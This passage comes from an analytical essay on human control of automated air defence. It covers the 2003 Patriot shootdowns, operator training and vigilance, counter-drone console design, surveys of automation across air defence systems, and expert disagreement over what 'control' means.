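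Patriot's error rate in 2003 looks high or very low depending on the denominator. The Defense Science Board recorded nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000 flights. The Board reasoned that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur somewhere.

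Bode and Watts chose their four cases because an aircraft had been shot down in each. Studying only disasters is a sensible way to learn how control fails, but it gives no estimate of how often. Even if a change of watch had preceded all four shootdowns, that would be weak evidence that such changes raise the risk without a count of how many occurred with no shootdown.

Studying only shootdowns also leaves out mistakes that did no harm. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, and that the missiles missed only because of a technical fault in the ship's radar. The decision to fire belongs in the same category as the Gettysburg's, as does any case in which a crew had a friendly jet labelled as a missile and was about to fire when somebody spoke up. Those cases would be the most useful for learning what makes an operator's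 refusal to fire effective, and navies could find many of them in the recordings their ships already make.

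## Studies of air defence systems in service and their operators

Before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, when it was not yet in service. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the shootdowns did not surprise him, because he had urged the Army in 1992 to be cautious about Patriot's automatic mode. He returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), a note that the Army published.

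Researchers who study a system for decades, or interview its operators, learn about the training and uneventful shifts that inquiries rarely cover. But they seldom have a comparison group, so they can describe operators' work better than they can prove what would improve it.

### How Patriot's crews became monitors

Patriot's semi-automatic mode gave crews more help from the computer than earlier missile systems had, but a person still ordered every shot. The automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's rules for engaging targets had come from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads.

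Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. No airliner could stray into its path, and its designers could accept a high risk of error. Patriot used the same rules in lower airspace that it shares with airliners and friendly jets, and they were too rigid to handle ambiguous tracks. Patriot's automatic mode also gave the crew few points at which they could influence an engagement.

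When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use its automatic mode. The Army began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because a person can't carry out the steps of a ballistic missile engagement fast enough. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army was confident after the war. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Operators who had once run each engagement now monitored a computer and were supposed to step in if it made a mistake.

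Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains how his team reached this diagnosis. In the summer and autumn of 2004 they read documents from the shootdown inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, and watched crews train. They learned that operational tests had already shown that the software tended to misclassify tracks, but nobody had added this warning to the crews' training or procedures. Evaluators tested crews on the same routine drills they practised, so everyone mistook fluency in those drills for readiness.

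This is good evidence about how the Army prepared its crews, but weaker evidence about why two particular batteries fired, since other Patriot units had much the same training and did not shoot down a friendly aircraft. Hawley accepts part of this point. He thinks specialists in his field can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make with a machine, but not how many or when.

### Long quiet and sudden demand

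Hawley's 2004 study began when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Watching for something that hardly ever happens is tiring, and people can't keep it up for long. With each quiet week, the crew also has more reason to believe that the system is always right. When a doubtful track does appear, an operator who hasn't been handling the engagement must find out what the software has been doing before deciding whether to stop it. If catching up takes 30 seconds, a plausible figure, half of Vane's minute is gone. The operator may also be out of practice, because the software has been doing the work.

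*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports that Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. Training rarely includes such long watches, so most soldiers first practise staying alert through them when the missiles are live. Most of the laboratory experiments on overload studied frequent hostile changes, with no long quiet periods. A display that helps in those experiments may do little for a soldier eleven hours into an uneventful shift.

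### What the Army changed after 2003

The Army used to keep Patriot launchers on standby as an improvised safeguard. It replaced this practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The setting requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this returns Patriot from level 6, where the system fires unless someone vetoes it, to level 5.

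The Army also reworked the chain of people and headquarters that oversees each engagement, added situations like those of 2003 to its training, and taught trainees how to question the software's classification of a track. The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, went further after the second shootdown and barred batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for approval. No more of them came in that campaign, so the rule's effect on defence against them was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

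Hawley's team cared most about training. They and the Army's air defence school built a trial course in which expert instructors led soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice, a method meant to build judgement as well as routine. According to Armed Forces Journal, the results were positive on every criterion, including how well the training worked and how soldiers received it, but the article gives no scores. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but largely ignored the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

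Research suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent at a job like operating Patriot, but the Army's personnel system routinely reassigned people before then. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of testing, concluded in a report on a Patriot trial around 2010 that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, according to Hawley, courses were not much longer, the Army still reassigned crews too soon, and crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 in operational tests, particularly when something unexpected happened.

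The tests show that the changes did not eliminate such mistakes, but he doesn't say how often they occurred, so it is unclear whether they became rarer. Weapon Safe gives the crew back the power to refuse, which is one part of the working test for human control. It does not give them better information, and a soldier who has never learned where the software goes wrong will probably consent to whatever it proposes. American law has long required "positive human control" of such systems without defining it, and in Hawley's experience officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

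JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* argues that no amount of training can make up for a confusing display that hides what the automation is doing. But Hawley's team found that each improvement to the design also created more to teach, because it changed how crews used the system.

### What Patriot soldiers think goes wrong

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each sorted eight cards, each naming a problem, by how much the problem could harm a mission. A score of 8 means the most harmful. The averages below leave out three participants.

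| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what mode the system is in | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Having to do two jobs at once | 2.8 |

The soldiers ranked automation bias next to last, although Hawley's team had blamed it for the shootdowns. Most said that instructors had stressed the consequences so heavily that no crew would now simply go along with the system when deciding to fire. They may be right, which would be a real success for the retraining. But a card sort only ranks problems, so it can't show that a low-ranked one is rare, and someone who trusts a machine too much will find it hard to notice. The warrant officers, the system's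 technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others did, though Drzymala and colleagues had too few people in each group to compare them properly.

The top and bottom of the table are also connected, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault or enemy interference alters the picture has no particular reason to doubt it. That operator will look biased towards the machine, but the actual problem is a lack of knowledge. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. The 15 operators in the sample averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers.

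The soldiers said that a crowded screen made it easier to fix on one track and neglect the rest, especially for beginners, but some thought that repeated exercises with many targets solved this problem. Nobody asked them to compare displays. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training but did not test them. The changes included teaching why the system behaves as it does and grading the crew's skills as well as whether the missile got through.

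### Counter-drone consoles

Clutter is a more pressing problem for people who watch for small drones. A small drone can look like a bird on radar and may repeatedly disappear behind buildings. Operators have to check the radar against cameras and radio receivers, which can give conflicting readings, and may have only a few tens of seconds to do it. Recommended tests for their consoles involve tens of tracks at once. Operators need enough of the evidence to tell a drone from a bird, but they don't have time to review all of it for every track.

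Doroftei and colleagues, whose three-layer display was described earlier, try to avoid this problem by adding a little to the map to save the operator a lot of searching. A track's symbol fades as its data ages, so that nobody relies on a position that is half a minute old. Selecting a track automatically turns a camera towards it. High-priority alerts include the latest image, a short history of the track and any radio identification. If the software changes its assessment of a track, it gives a brief reason. A similar cue for old data might have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, whose IFF display sometimes showed stale replies.

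Some of the advice is harder to accept. Doroftei and colleagues want consoles to group alerts and suppress rapid repeats about the same track. This would reduce the number of alerts on screen, but a repeat may be the one that matters if the track has just turned towards a runway. They also found a quick replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds useful, whereas people in the experiment by St. John and colleagues did no better with basic replay than with the map alone. The two findings may be compatible, because recovering one lost drone is a different task from finding every change after an interruption.

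This evidence is difficult to assess because the researchers do not name the systems in their trials or publish the number of operators or the size of any improvement. Many of these operators also have no weapon. Most EU countries allow authorised bodies to detect drones but let only the military or specialised police stop them, so civilian operators usually judge a track and call somebody.

The measures that Doroftei and colleagues propose for future trials also have a gap, because they don't include how often an operator wrongly clears a real threat. The trials would record how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, get a camera on the target and reach a verdict, as well as false alarms and any slowing of the console under load. A console could therefore score very well even if its design led operators to rush and classify every track as a bird. Testers know which tracks are drones,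 so they could easily add the missing figure.

When an operator dismisses an alert, the console automatically records why. This minor feature could be valuable because accident reports lack records of correct decisions not to act.

Ukrainian crews have found another way to learn more about a track. According to *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), an opinion piece by Stanislav Gryshyn in sUAS News, jamming and the number of incoming threats in 2022 overwhelmed a system in which launcher crews waited for orders from a command centre. Officers began using whatever they could find, including civilian flight-tracking apps and messages from volunteers who had heard an engine. Drone teams then joined the air defence crews. An operator can now watch live video of an attacking Shahed drone and decide on the spot, with the crew's own radar switched off so that it doesn't attract a missile. Gryshyn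 says reaction times fell from minutes to seconds.

If that is accurate, these crews gained both information and time, which almost none of the displays in the experiments provided. Crews can identify an aircraft from a picture of its wings when a radar symbol leaves its identity unclear. However, Gryshyn names no unit and gives no reaction times. He cites an interception rate of about 91% since mid-2024 as a sign of faster decisions, but he gives no earlier rate for comparison, and better weapons could have produced the same result. He doesn't mention mistakes. A crew that stops waiting for headquarters may also stop receiving information about friendly flights, which the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked.

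### Twenty-eight systems and a falling standard

Hawley knew one system very well, while Bode and Watts looked for the same pattern across 28 air defence systems. At least 60 states have operated these systems. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six are built to stop ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts chose systems from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included systems from the leading developers of autonomous weapons, some that had shot down airliners, and two, Phalanx and Iron Dome, that campaigners had described as unproblematic.

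Bode and Watts recorded each system's upgrades and automated functions. Where they could find the data, they also recorded two rough indicators of how much room is left for a person: the number of targets the system can handle at once, and its response time in automatic mode, from detecting a target to engaging it. Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's long-range S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about an attack, and stop it if necessary, in six seconds.

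Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have left operators with less and less to decide. States bought these systems, used them for decades and seldom had to defend the operator's role in public. Bode and Watts's larger argument is that this changed what everybody expects, so that giving a person a few seconds to object became an accepted form of human control before diplomats had begun to discuss what the phrase should mean. A treaty requiring human control could then write that low standard into law while appearing to be strict.

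The catalogue supports the claim about machines better than the claim about people. A six-second response time is how quickly the system can act alone, not how long its crew has to decide. A missile flying at 600 knots needs about 49 seconds to cover 15 kilometres, the rough reach of the short-range systems. A fast computer could leave the crew part of that time to think, or the navy could let the system act without them. At 2,000 knots the missile takes 15 seconds, so there is hardly any choice. Whether a given ship's crew is involved depends on its rules of engagement, which Bode and Watts acknowledge are secret. They also relied on manufacturers' advertising and other public material, and describe their entries as indicative.

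Some of the history also doesn't fit a steady decline in human control. After 2003, Patriot crews got a consent button, and the Air Force took back the authority to fire. Bode and Watts themselves describe an upgrade to the French Crotale system that added an infrared camera so that operators could see their targets before firing. An American law of 1987 already required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system could fire, but it did not define the phrase, which makes it hard to prove that the standard for human control has fallen since.

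Their argument is still persuasive, because exemptions follow existing practice. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts many supervised defensive systems from its senior-level review. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, suggested in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control.

### Whether limits set in advance can count as control

The campaign's reasons were that such systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled settings, target munitions and not people, and let a person override them. Behind these reasons is the strongest reply to Bode and Watts, that some attacks leave no time to approve each shot. Hawley criticises Patriot but agrees that a mass ballistic missile attack requires a highly automatic system, and he warns that holding it back too much is also a mistake. An officer who sets the limits the day before also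 has time to think, consult a lawyer and check the flight schedules, which nobody can do in six seconds.

Whether those limits amount to control depends first on whether they separate attackers from everything else. Safeguard worked at high altitudes, where its surroundings made this separation possible. At lower altitudes the limits have to use things a radar can measure, such as speed and angle of descent, and no setting is safe. A system with too narrow a description of its target ignores a missile that flies slightly slower than expected. Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a Tornado returning home, and nobody had fitted its limits to the known threat from Iraq.

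Limiting the time a system spends in automatic mode also reduces the risk to friendly aircraft. In a hypothetical case, 40 friendly aircraft an hour pass within range of a battery, and its software mistakes one in 20,000 for a missile. If the battery is left on automatic all day, it will fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 20 days. If the crew switches the mode on for only half an hour a day, that falls to about once every 1,000 days. Choosing when to switch it on is real control, exercised by someone with time to think, but it depends on having warning of the attack. Without warning, the mode must stay on, and the commander has little left to decide. Friendly jets may also be coming and going with damaged transponders during the half-hour of a raid, which would make each of them more likely to be misidentified.

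Everyone involved also has to remember the limits. In the second Patriot shootdown, an officer gave an order that was fatal but would have been harmless in another mode. The soldiers who talked to Drzymala and colleagues ranked losing track of the mode in the middle of their list of problems, and some thought training had dealt with it.

Bode and Watts hold that control at the moment of use is decisive. That seems too strict for a ship's gun in open water if only missiles about to hit the ship would meet its limits for firing. It seems right for a battery near a busy airfield, where an aircraft will sooner or later meet the battery's limits and somebody has to notice. A six-second window for a veto adds little in either case, and a government that relies on limits set beforehand should have to show that they work without the veto.

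### Twelve experts and eight machines

A treaty that allowed people to control weapons through limits set in advance would need several professions to agree on what to look for. Researchers from the Netherlands and Australia tested for such agreement by interviewing twelve experts in 2024, and published the results in 2025. Four of the experts worked in human factors, four in engineering or artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military.

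Each expert considered eight examples, including an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar, and an imaginary miniature drone that targets people using facial recognition. The interviewer picked three at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how the third differed. In this method, called the repertory grid, people supply their own concepts rather than choose from a set list. The expert then rated all eight examples on each concept from 1 to 5.

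The twelve experts produced 156 concepts in total. After merging those that seemed to mean the same thing, the researchers had 17 that came up at least twice and 26 that only one person mentioned. They set the rest aside as unclear. The most common concepts were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control, and whether the system has a physical body. No concept came up in all twelve interviews. The average overlap between two experts was about 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. At that level, two people who each named ten concepts would share about three.

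Even when experts used the same concept, they sometimes applied it differently. Their ratings varied most on trust, training, moral sensitivity and whether the machine counted as a member of the team. Some thought the drone that finds its targets by facial recognition was highly immoral because the technology is unreliable, while others saw no basic difference between that drone and the munition that targets radars. Several wanted to know more about how a system had been tested and where it would be used before judging it.

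The low overlap probably exaggerates the disagreement. The interviewers asked for differences, so they got a wide variety of answers, and somebody who didn't mention training may still think it essential. The merging was also a matter of judgement, and only one of the twelve people was a soldier, so the results can't be generalised to the military. They still make it unlikely that a phrase such as "appropriate control" means the same thing to the engineer who builds a system and the lawyer who reviews it.

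None of the eight examples in the interview was an air defence console. The interview would be more useful here if the examples were a single Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, in automatic mode and with Weapon Safe on, and if some of the people sorting them had worked the night shift.
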